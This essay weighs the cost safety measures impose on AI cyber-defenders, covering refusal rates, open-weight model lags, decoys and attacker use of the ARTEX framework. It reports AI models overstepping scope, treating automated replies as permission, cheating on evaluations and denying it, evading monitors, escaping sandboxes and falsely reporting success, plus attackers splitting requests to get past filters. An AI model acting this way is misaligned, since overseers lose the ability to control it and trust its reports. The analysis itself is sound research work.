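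Astra often asked for permission before it attacked in the simulation, which neither of the older models ever did. The automated reply was to use its best judgement, and Astra sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Asking first is good if a person answers, but security teams delegate work partly so that nobody has to stay up overnight. An agent that takes silence or a stock reply as consent isn't ready to work unsupervised.

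Models from developers other than OpenAI also overstep. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that every model in AISI's cyber evaluations sometimes tried to cheat, which AISI defines as taking a prohibited or out-of-scope action to reach the goal. Sol tried in 12.6% of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. When AISI questioned the models afterwards, they often did not acknowledge the attempt, so a team that relies on an agent's own account might miss the violation.

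Monitoring can replace some of this trust. OpenAI now monitors all of Astra's external work with tools for signs of misalignment, which it says takes significant computing power. It also reports that Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than Sol's, and that Astra can sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors when a tester instructs it to. AISI notes that OpenAI's standard safeguards should block the behaviour AISI saw, but that monitoring and isolation could become less reliable as models improve.

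### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

On the day AISI published its result, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its scope and for telling users what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). In OpenAI's tests, the model was also more deceptive than its predecessor.

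According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model was less prone to "model laziness", or stopping before it had finished a task. But it also carried on without asking for permission, and sometimes used external tools or services when that could be unsafe. Jain said it is hard to keep an agent within its scope while still letting it push through obstacles.

Defensive agents need to be persistent and stay within the scope of their task. An agent that gives up when a patch fails leaves the flaw open, while a persistent agent that ignores its scope may switch off a firewall to install the patch. GPT-6.1 Astra became more persistent but worse at staying in scope, which shows that usefulness and alignment don't always improve together. OpenAI planned to investigate why scope-keeping got worse, but hasn't shown that greater persistence caused it.

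Part of the alignment tax from the decision also took the form of a delay. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, a Turkish news report from early December, says that OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra two weeks earlier. Customers therefore waited several weeks longer than planned for a successor to GPT-6 Astra, though OpenAI may have spent part of that time on improvements unrelated to alignment.

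A separate incident that month shows why OpenAI was reluctant to rely on containment. On 20 September, an agent in training that OpenAI had meant to work offline got past a network restriction and reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that monitoring alerted OpenAI after 15 minutes and that OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. The agent was not GPT-6.1 Astra. A smaller security team would probably take longer to react, and a fast agent can do a lot of damage in two hours.

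### Honest models and decoys

A model trained to be honest might refuse to help make decoys, which are one of defenders' oldest methods. A decoy is a fake password file, server or account that no legitimate user has any reason to touch. When an intruder opens it, the security team gets an alert.

The honesty tests in OpenAI's system card give little reason to expect honesty training to make a model worse at producing decoys. They measure whether the model deceives its own user, for instance by claiming that it ran a check when it didn't. A model can pass these tests and still write a convincing fake password file for a user who knows it is fake. Refusal training seems more likely to be an obstacle, because a request for a fake login page looks much like a request for help with phishing. A developer could check for both problems by asking a model for the same set of decoys before and after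 each kind of training.

Defenders would lose fairly little if a model refused to create or place decoys, because an ordinary program can do both, though an AI model could make the decoys more convincing and keep them up to date.

Decoys may work particularly well against AI attackers. Horizon3, a security company, reported in June 2026 that 21 AI models fell for decoys 78.5% of the time, compared with 37% for human hackers, and some models did so more than 90% of the time. Horizon3's chief executive, Snehal Antani, says in The Straits Times' *Decoys, safe AI hacking help cyberdefenders counter AI-powered attacks* that the models learned from public security data and have little information about how a particular organisation arranges its network, so they tend to open files that look valuable based on their training data.

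These figures come from a vendor, Horizon3, which sells automated attack tests. Antani's claim that good decoys can make AI attackers "completely obsolete" goes well beyond the figures. He concedes that a capable attacker may recognise a decoy, and he also recommends patching and access limits. The study predates GPT-6 Astra, so newer models may be harder to fool. Ensign InfoSecurity, another security company, found in August that all ten frontier models it tested could break into its test system, but that at least half had trouble consistently stealing login details and moving between systems. An intruder would be most likely to meet a decoy at those stages.

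Decoys give attackers a robustness problem of their own, because their agents have to read material that an opponent has prepared. An attacker could train an agent to be suspicious of password files, but it would then probably ignore some real ones. Attackers with unrestricted open-weight models have the same problem, since removing a model's refusals does not help with it.

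## How far the tax leaves defenders behind attackers

Most of the methods that made defenders' models more useful are public, so attackers can use them too. Let c_D be the capability of the defender's model before post-training and c_A that of the attacker's. Both sides add g, the gain from methods anyone can copy, such as training a model to follow instructions. The defender also gains t from trusting its agents with more access, and loses r to refusals and filters. Then:

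defender = c_D + g + t − r

attacker = c_A + g

defender's lead = (c_D − c_A) + t − r

The copied gain g raises both sides' scores equally, so it does not change the gap between them. In the invented set of 100 security tasks, suppose the defender's base model solves 15 and the attacker's solves 5. Helpfulness training adds 45 to each, and restrictions reduce the defender's total by 15, so the defender solves 45 and the attacker 50. If the training had added only 20, they would have solved 20 and 25, and the defender would still be 5 behind. If trusted agents let the defender solve another 10 tasks, it would be 5 ahead in both cases.

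A developer choosing a training method compares its own model with and without that method, so all of g counts. A negative tax against the base model is therefore good evidence that a method will spread, as RLHF did, but it doesn't help predict which side will win once both use the method.

Adding the terms is a simplification. If training instead multiplied each side's score by four, the defender would go from 15 tasks to 60 and the attacker from 5 to 20. The defender's lead would grow from 10 tasks to 40, but the ratio of their scores would stay at three to one. Restrictions that reduced the defender's score by a quarter would cut that ratio to 2.25, however large the gain from training.

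### Gains that attackers cannot fully copy

If attackers reproduce only a share k of the gain g, the defender's lead grows by (1 − k)g. Attackers who reproduced two-thirds of the 45-point gain would solve 35 tasks, and the defender would be 10 tasks ahead despite the restrictions.

Developers keep some methods secret, but a rival can copy much of the result by training on the model's answers, which is called distillation. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Michael Kratsios, a US science adviser, accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of distilling Anthropic's Fable to improve its model Kimi K3. K3 scores well on general benchmarks but far below the leading US models on attack skills. The Decoder suggests this might be because Anthropic's filters block advanced attack requests, leaving few such answers to train on. If that is right, the filters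 that cause defenders to lose r also lower k.

The explanation fits the scores, but Moonshot might instead have trained K3 less on security, and test scores can't confirm that any distillation took place. Copying also gets easier with time. A secret method gives its owner a lead only until rivals find it or something as good, so defenders who rely on secret methods have to keep finding new ones.

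### Whether both sides can use the same strategies

Paul Christiano considered a more general version of this contest in his 2019 essay *The strategy-stealing assumption*. The assumption is that people with aligned AI can use any strategy for gaining influence that an unaligned AI could use. If it holds and they start with 99% of the world's resources, they should end up with about 99% of the influence over the long-term future.

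The name "strategy-stealing" comes from a proof about symmetric two-player games in which an extra move never hurts. The second player can't have a guaranteed winning plan, because if such a plan existed, the first player could make any opening move and then follow it. Christiano borrows only the intuition, since real conflicts are rarely symmetric and don't proceed in turns. His version requires only that an equally good strategy exists, not that anyone imitthe opponent.

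When both sides start with equal models, the assumption requires t − r to be zero or better. An alignment tax is therefore one way the assumption can fail, and Christiano discusses several others. Some critics think it has too many exceptions to be useful. Others use it as a checklist. For a given conflict, they ask why the weaker side couldn't do what the stronger side does, and how much each reason matters.

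One critic's example shows how two players with the same moves can fare differently. Player A values its own win at 3, B's win at 2 and a shared loss at 0. Player B values its own win at 3 and everything else at 0. Starting with A, each player may press a button, pass or surrender. Pressing gives a player a 60% chance of winning and a 40% chance of ruining both. If both pass, each has an even chance of winning. If A passes, B will press, because pressing is worth 1.8 to B (60% of 3) and passing is worth only 1.5. A can foresee this, so passing is worth 1.2 to A (60% of 2). Pressing is worth 1.8 to A and surrendering is worth 2, so A surrenders.

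A hospital facing an extortionist who is willing to destroy its records is in A's position. Giving both a better model doesn't help the hospital, because the hospital's weakness is that it has more to lose.

Defenders also have options that attackers lack. The developers of seL4, a small operating-system core, proved mathematically that their code is free of whole classes of flaws. An attacker can't undo such a proof with a more capable model, but may still get in through software the proof doesn't cover.

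Discussions of far more powerful AI tend to be more pessimistic. *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (Byrnes, 2022) considers artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI with broad human-level ability or better. It argues that good AGIs would fail to stop bad ones in many scenarios, partly because people wouldn't trust the good ones enough. In that case t would stay small however well-behaved the defending system was. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* adds that defensive AI has to obey the law and attackers' AI doesn't. A company under attack already faces this limit, since it generally can't legally break into the attacker's servers.

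### A tax that changes as AI improves

So far r has been a fixed number. *Safety tax functions* (Cotton-Barratt, 2024) instead treats the burden of safety as a curve that depends on how capable a technology has become. Unlike the alignment tax, its safety tax is the ratio of the spending needed for safety to the spending on capability, so it can't be negative. If $10 million of safety work is needed for every $100 million of capability work, the tax is 10%.

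Some safety problems have a lasting solution, such as error-correcting codes for noisy signals, and cost little once solved. Others keep coming back. Cotton-Barratt's example is computer security, where any one flaw often has a clean fix but new infrastructure keeps opening new routes for attack. He expects the tax on most technologies to peak between the weak systems, which need little safety work, and the mature ones, which people already know how to make safe. In between, someone has to pay for the research as well as the precautions.

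He thinks the height of the peak matters most for whether competitors can agree to pay, followed by how suddenly it arrives, how long it lasts and how much spending is still needed in the long run. He expects the peak for AI to come when systems are mildly to moderately superintelligent, meaning somewhat beyond human ability.

Some burdens on defenders eased in 2026 while others grew. Anthropic's filters blocked less defensive work after the company revised them, which looks like the tax falling after a small peak. But being rerouted to an older model put users at a greater disadvantage with the next release. A single measurement of r can therefore go out of date within months.

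A spending ratio also implies a delay. If progress is proportional to spending and the budget is fixed, a developer with a 10% safety tax needs 13.2 months to do a year's capability work. Each year it falls about another month behind a rival that spends nothing on safety. The delay is smaller if some of the safety work also improves the product, as honesty training may.

Whether developers will spend on safety is a separate question. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, quevivasbien's summary of work with Robert Trager and Nicholas Emery-Xu, describes competitors who divide their spending between safety and performance. Safety spending determines the chance of a disaster, and performance spending determines how well they compete. A criminal who expects other people to suffer the disaster has little reason to spend anything on safety.

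### Turning a tax into failed jobs, months and task length

Refusals add up over a job with several steps, as false alarms do. In the student defence competition, models refused 12.2% of requests. If a job has five steps, the model refuses each independently at that rate, and one refusal ends the job, then the chance of finishing is:

0.878⁵ = 0.52, or 52%

The 52% figure assumes that refusals are independent. If they all fell on the same jobs, 88% of jobs would succeed. The figure also depends on the mix of tasks. At the competition's refusal rates, only 23% of jobs would finish without a refusal if each had one step of log analysis, incident response, malware analysis, vulnerability assessment and system hardening. If analysts could get half of all refused requests through by rewording them, the original 52% would rise to 73%.

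Expressing a tax as a capability lag requires a rate of progress. Suppose a general index of capability rises 15 points a year and restrictions lower the defender's score by 5 points. Five points is four months of progress, so on this index the defender does no better than someone using the unrestricted model of four months ago.

Converting points to months at 15 points a year assumes steady progress, and it can overstate a lag by almost a factor of two. On the Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks, open-weight models trailed closed ones by an average of 8 points, or four months, from January to May 2026. The conversion would give 6.4 months. An earlier Epoch AI estimate equated about 7 points with three months, where the conversion gives 5.6. One reason may be that the frontier moves in jumps. A large release adds several points to the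 gap at once, but a month later it has added only one month to the lag.

The comparison with an older model is also misleading for filters, because they lower performance on only a few kinds of task. A model with filters could score just 5 points lower on a general index and still do almost no exploit work.

Finally, suppose the length of task that models can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need, doubles every d months. A lag of L months then divides that length by 2^(L/d). AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that d was roughly eight months for cyber tasks in tests up to 2025. AISI saw some of its largest jumps after that estimate, in April 2026, so the table also includes a faster rate.

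| Capability lag | Task length divided by, if it doubles every 8 months | Task length divided by, if it doubles every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| 7 months | 1.8 | 3.4 |
| 10 months | 2.4 | 5.7 |

If the best model can handle 20-hour tasks, a defender four months behind can delegate tasks of about 14 hours at the slower doubling rate and 10 hours at the faster one. This assumes that the doubling rate stays constant and that both sides need the same success rate. If progress speeds up, the same lag in months puts the defender further behind in the work it can delegate.

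### How far open-weight models trail

Attackers also have a capability lag if safeguards keep them away from the best closed models. The size of that lag determines how large a tax defenders can bear before they lose their lead. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, matched each open-weight model with the earlier closed models that performed about as well. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* has since provided an estimate specifically for cyber skills.

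| Test | Best open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, internal tests of models from January to September 2025 | not named | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, short cyber tasks, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated network attacks, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | just under 7 months |
| Epoch, general index, May 2026 | average of several | 4 months |
| Epoch, cyber index, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

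AISI regards the network attacks as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer of them. The network attacks also lack active defenders, and when a model stalls, AISI can't tell whether it lacked a security skill or lost track of a long plan. AISI didn't tune its set-up for the open-weight models, so it probably underestimates them slightly. Safeguards hardly interfered. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but a few repeat attempts got past the refusal.

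Benchmarks that anyone can download may make open-weight models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models* compares public with private tests and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. AISI's own tasks should be less affected than a general index built on public benchmarks.

A lag in months also describes only past progress. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) explains that GLM-5.2 scored 51 on one index, matching a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, while Claude Fable 5 had already scored 60. The 3.4-month lag measures how long ago the frontier passed 51 and does not predict when open-weight models will reach 60. AISI's estimate has the same limit, because GLM-5.2 matched models from before the April jump, and AISI does not predict when open-weight models will repeat that jump.

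Current scores show a much wider gap than "four months" suggests. The Decoder reports the results of a joint test of Kimi K3 by AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI. The institutes switched off the US models' safeguards for the test.

| Test | Leading US models | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 76.2% | 32.2% | 24.4% |
| Full control of the program, of 41 flaws | 20 | 0 | 0 |
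| Average steps in a 32-step network attack | 28.5 | 17 | 11 |

When a defender's request triggers a public filter, Claude Opus 4.8 takes over from Fable 5.1. Opus 4.8 completed 35% of ExploitBench's steps, about the same as Kimi K3's 32.2%, so rerouting removes nearly all of the defender's lead in building exploits over an attacker with K3. A defender with Mythos 5.1, which completed up to 79%, keeps that lead. The comparison is rough because Anthropic and the institutes ran their tests separately, so a difference of a few points means little. Newer open-weight models may also do better than K3.

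Price favours attackers. AISI estimates that a long run on the simulated network cost $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make 71 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one Opus run. The extra attempts are a real advantage if failures are mostly bad luck, but they add little if the model gets stuck at the same step every time.

### Training pauses as a cost in time

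Cotton-Barratt notes that almost all additional work may have to go into safety for a while after a large jump in capability. OpenAI did something similar in August 2026. Axios reported that the company had paused reinforcement learning aimed at deployment on its latest models for two weeks. OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

If a pause delays a release by w months and the frontier normally gains s points a month, everyone waiting for the release temporarily loses s × w points. At 15 points a year, a two-week delay sets them back about 0.6 points. If the length of tasks that models can handle doubles every four months, the same delay leaves the longest manageable task about 8% shorter than it would have been. With open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier, a two-week delay uses up roughly a tenth of the defenders' head start.

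That assumes the pause delays the release by its full length, though staff could have spent the two weeks on other work the model needed. It also assumes that other developers carry on. Attackers who abuse OpenAI's models or train on their answers have to wait too, so the delay sets defenders back only against rival developers that haven't paused. One pause of this length is a short delay, but eight in a year would add up to nearly four months, about the whole lead by AISI's lower estimate.

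The calculation leaves out the purpose of the pause, which was to prevent another attack like the one OpenAI's models had just made on Hugging Face. If the pause does prevent one, it saves defenders work that no capability index measures.

### Which models attackers chose

ARTEX, an open-source program for authorised security tests, provides evidence of what attackers use in practice, whereas benchmarks show only what they could use. The operator sets a goal, and AI agents plan and carry out the attack using a model the operator chooses. ARTEX's developer released it in July 2026, and Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* reports that attackers were using it within weeks.

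In November, Check Point's *Inside ARTEX* (2026) counted 2,557 systems that had hosted the program, 1,608 of them live and reachable from the internet. According to IT-Online, Check Point also found ten misconfigured systems that exposed their whole databases, including the operators' instructions and choice of models. The operators mostly chose Chinese models, most often from the DeepSeek Flash family, though three of the ten systems were configured with American models. Check Point saw safeguards trigger only with Claude Opus 5.5, and the operator using it then switched to more permissive Chinese models.

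The safeguards therefore lowered c_A in the equation, but only by the difference between Opus 5.5 and the replacement. They may not be the main reason for DeepSeek's popularity, however. One operator spent about two weeks using agents to steal certificates for signing iPhone apps. The agents processed some 36 billion tokens, which Check Point estimates cost between $700 and $1,500. At the rate AISI paid for Opus 4.5 and 4.6, the same number of tokens would have cost about $30,000. An FBI alert, described in The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks*, lists capability, low cost and a lack of visible guardrails as reasons for choosing the Flash models, but does not separate their effects.

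Ten systems are a small sample, and Check Point could look inside them only because their operators had been careless. Other cases follow a similar pattern, with exceptions:

- The attacker who broke into South Korean financial institutions relied mainly on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash but also ran Claude Code and Grok, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online*.
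- Vapor Panda, a group linked to China, targeted more than 200 organisations with ARTEX, mostly running DeepSeek, as iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* reports. It also used another commercial model that investigators couldn't identify.
- In a separate campaign, an attacker tried Claude, Codex and several other tools before using DeepSeek. Callahan, in *DeepSeek Became the Attack Engine Because It Had the Fewest Guardrails*, attributes the choice to safety controls. Unit 42, which investigated the case, found that DeepSeek did most of the reasoning during the attack.

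Attackers most commonly abuse mainstream commercial models, according to an August report from Check Point, summarised in THE Journal's *Check Point Researchers* (2026). They often do this by breaking a malicious request into harmless-looking steps, and they also steal other people's login details for AI services. The Vanguard USA adds that Amazon found an ARTEX campaign in which attackers used AI billed to stolen keys to search for more keys. Attackers who don't pay for a model have no reason to prefer a cheap one.

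Whether restrictions help defenders overall thus depends on whom they actually restrict. The table reuses the invented example, in which attackers who cannot access the best model have an open-weight one that solves 50 tasks.

| Who faces restrictions on the best model | Defender solves | Attacker solves | Defender's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Everybody | 45 | 50 | −5 |
| Everybody except verified defenders | 60 | 50 | +10 |

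With these numbers, defenders do best under restrictions with verified access, second best under no restrictions, and worst under restrictions without verified access. If attackers regularly got past the safeguards or stole a verified account, they would solve close to 60 tasks in every row. Defenders with verified access would then lose their advantage over attackers, and defenders without it would be about 15 tasks behind.

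ARTEX also provides a case in which inaccurate reports hurt an attacker. In a cryptocurrency campaign, agents pursued 292 objectives and sent 400,791 messages without further prompting. Some reported cashing out stolen currency because a server had returned the word "success", but the attacker's wallet was empty and the campaign earned nothing. More reliable reporting would have helped this attacker, though checking the wallet was enough to reveal the failure.

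### An adversary with the leading system

Most of the ARTEX users that investigators have caught were using models well below the frontier. iTnews quotes a Google researcher who calls the Vapor Panda campaign a warning shot from unsophisticated "skids", slang for people who run tools that others wrote. State groups use ARTEX too, and Infosecurity Magazine reports that Microsoft named four Chinese and two North Korean ones in November. A state might use a cheap, noisy tool for broad searches and save better tools, which investigators would be less likely to see, for the targets it cares about most.

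An adversary could also have the leading system, for instance by stealing a developer's weights or by being the developer's own government. The open-weight lag would then give defenders no protection. The adversary could remove the restrictions, so in the invented example it would solve 60 tasks against the public defender's 45. A verified defender would only match it, and the result would depend on t and on who used the model better.

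Something close to this happened at Hugging Face, where the attacking agents included an unreleased OpenAI prototype. The company ended the intrusion even though its defenders investigated with GLM-5.2, which gets less than half as far as the leading US models in AISI's simulated attack.

But those agents weren't pursuing a long-term plan against Hugging Face. An adversary that wanted to stay hidden for months would be a harder test. Evidence from criminals using cheap models is also weak evidence about the systems Christiano and Byrnes have in mind, which might outclass every human defender.

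### More or less than parity

A lead of zero doesn't mean an even fight, because attackers and defenders need different things. An attacker may need only one flaw. Suppose a system has n serious flaws, the defender finds and fixes each with probability q, and the attacker finds each remaining one with probability a. The chance that the attacker gets at least one is:

1 − (1 − (1 − q) · a)ⁿ

If a system has 20 flaws, and the defender has a 90% chance of fixing each one and the attacker a 50% chance of finding each one that remains, the attacker has a 64% chance of finding at least one unfixed flaw. If the attacker's chance of finding each remaining flaw is only 20%, the risk is still 33%. The defender is far better at finding flaws but still loses in a large share of cases. To get the risk below 10% against the stronger attacker, the defender would need about a 99% chance of fixing each flaw.

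Layers of protection help defenders. If an intruder has to pass four separate barriers and has an even chance at each, only about 6% of attempts get through. Many of these barriers need no AI. Microsoft believes ARTEX brings no new attack techniques, Infosecurity Magazine reports, so familiar measures such as limiting outgoing connections and capping requests still work against it. Microsoft also found that decoys reduced the attack traffic reaching real systems, according to Help Net Security.

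The same article describes a break-in at WorkOS, a company that provides tools for software developers. A researcher's ARTEX agent escaped from its test environment and got into an internal sales application. The application was open to the internet, accepted a predictable password meant for development, and didn't limit how much data a visitor could extract. A better defensive model might have noticed these flaws earlier, but an ordinary inspection would have too. About 64% of the working passwords and keys that the security company GitGuardian found in public code in 2022 were still valid four years later, though their owners could have replaced them without AI.

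A small disadvantage can matter most when it slows defenders down. Microsoft saw one ARTEX agent go from searching public code for passwords to stealing data in five minutes. An analyst who has to reword a refused request or wait for someone to approve an agent's next step could lose the data in that time, even with a more capable model than the attacker's.
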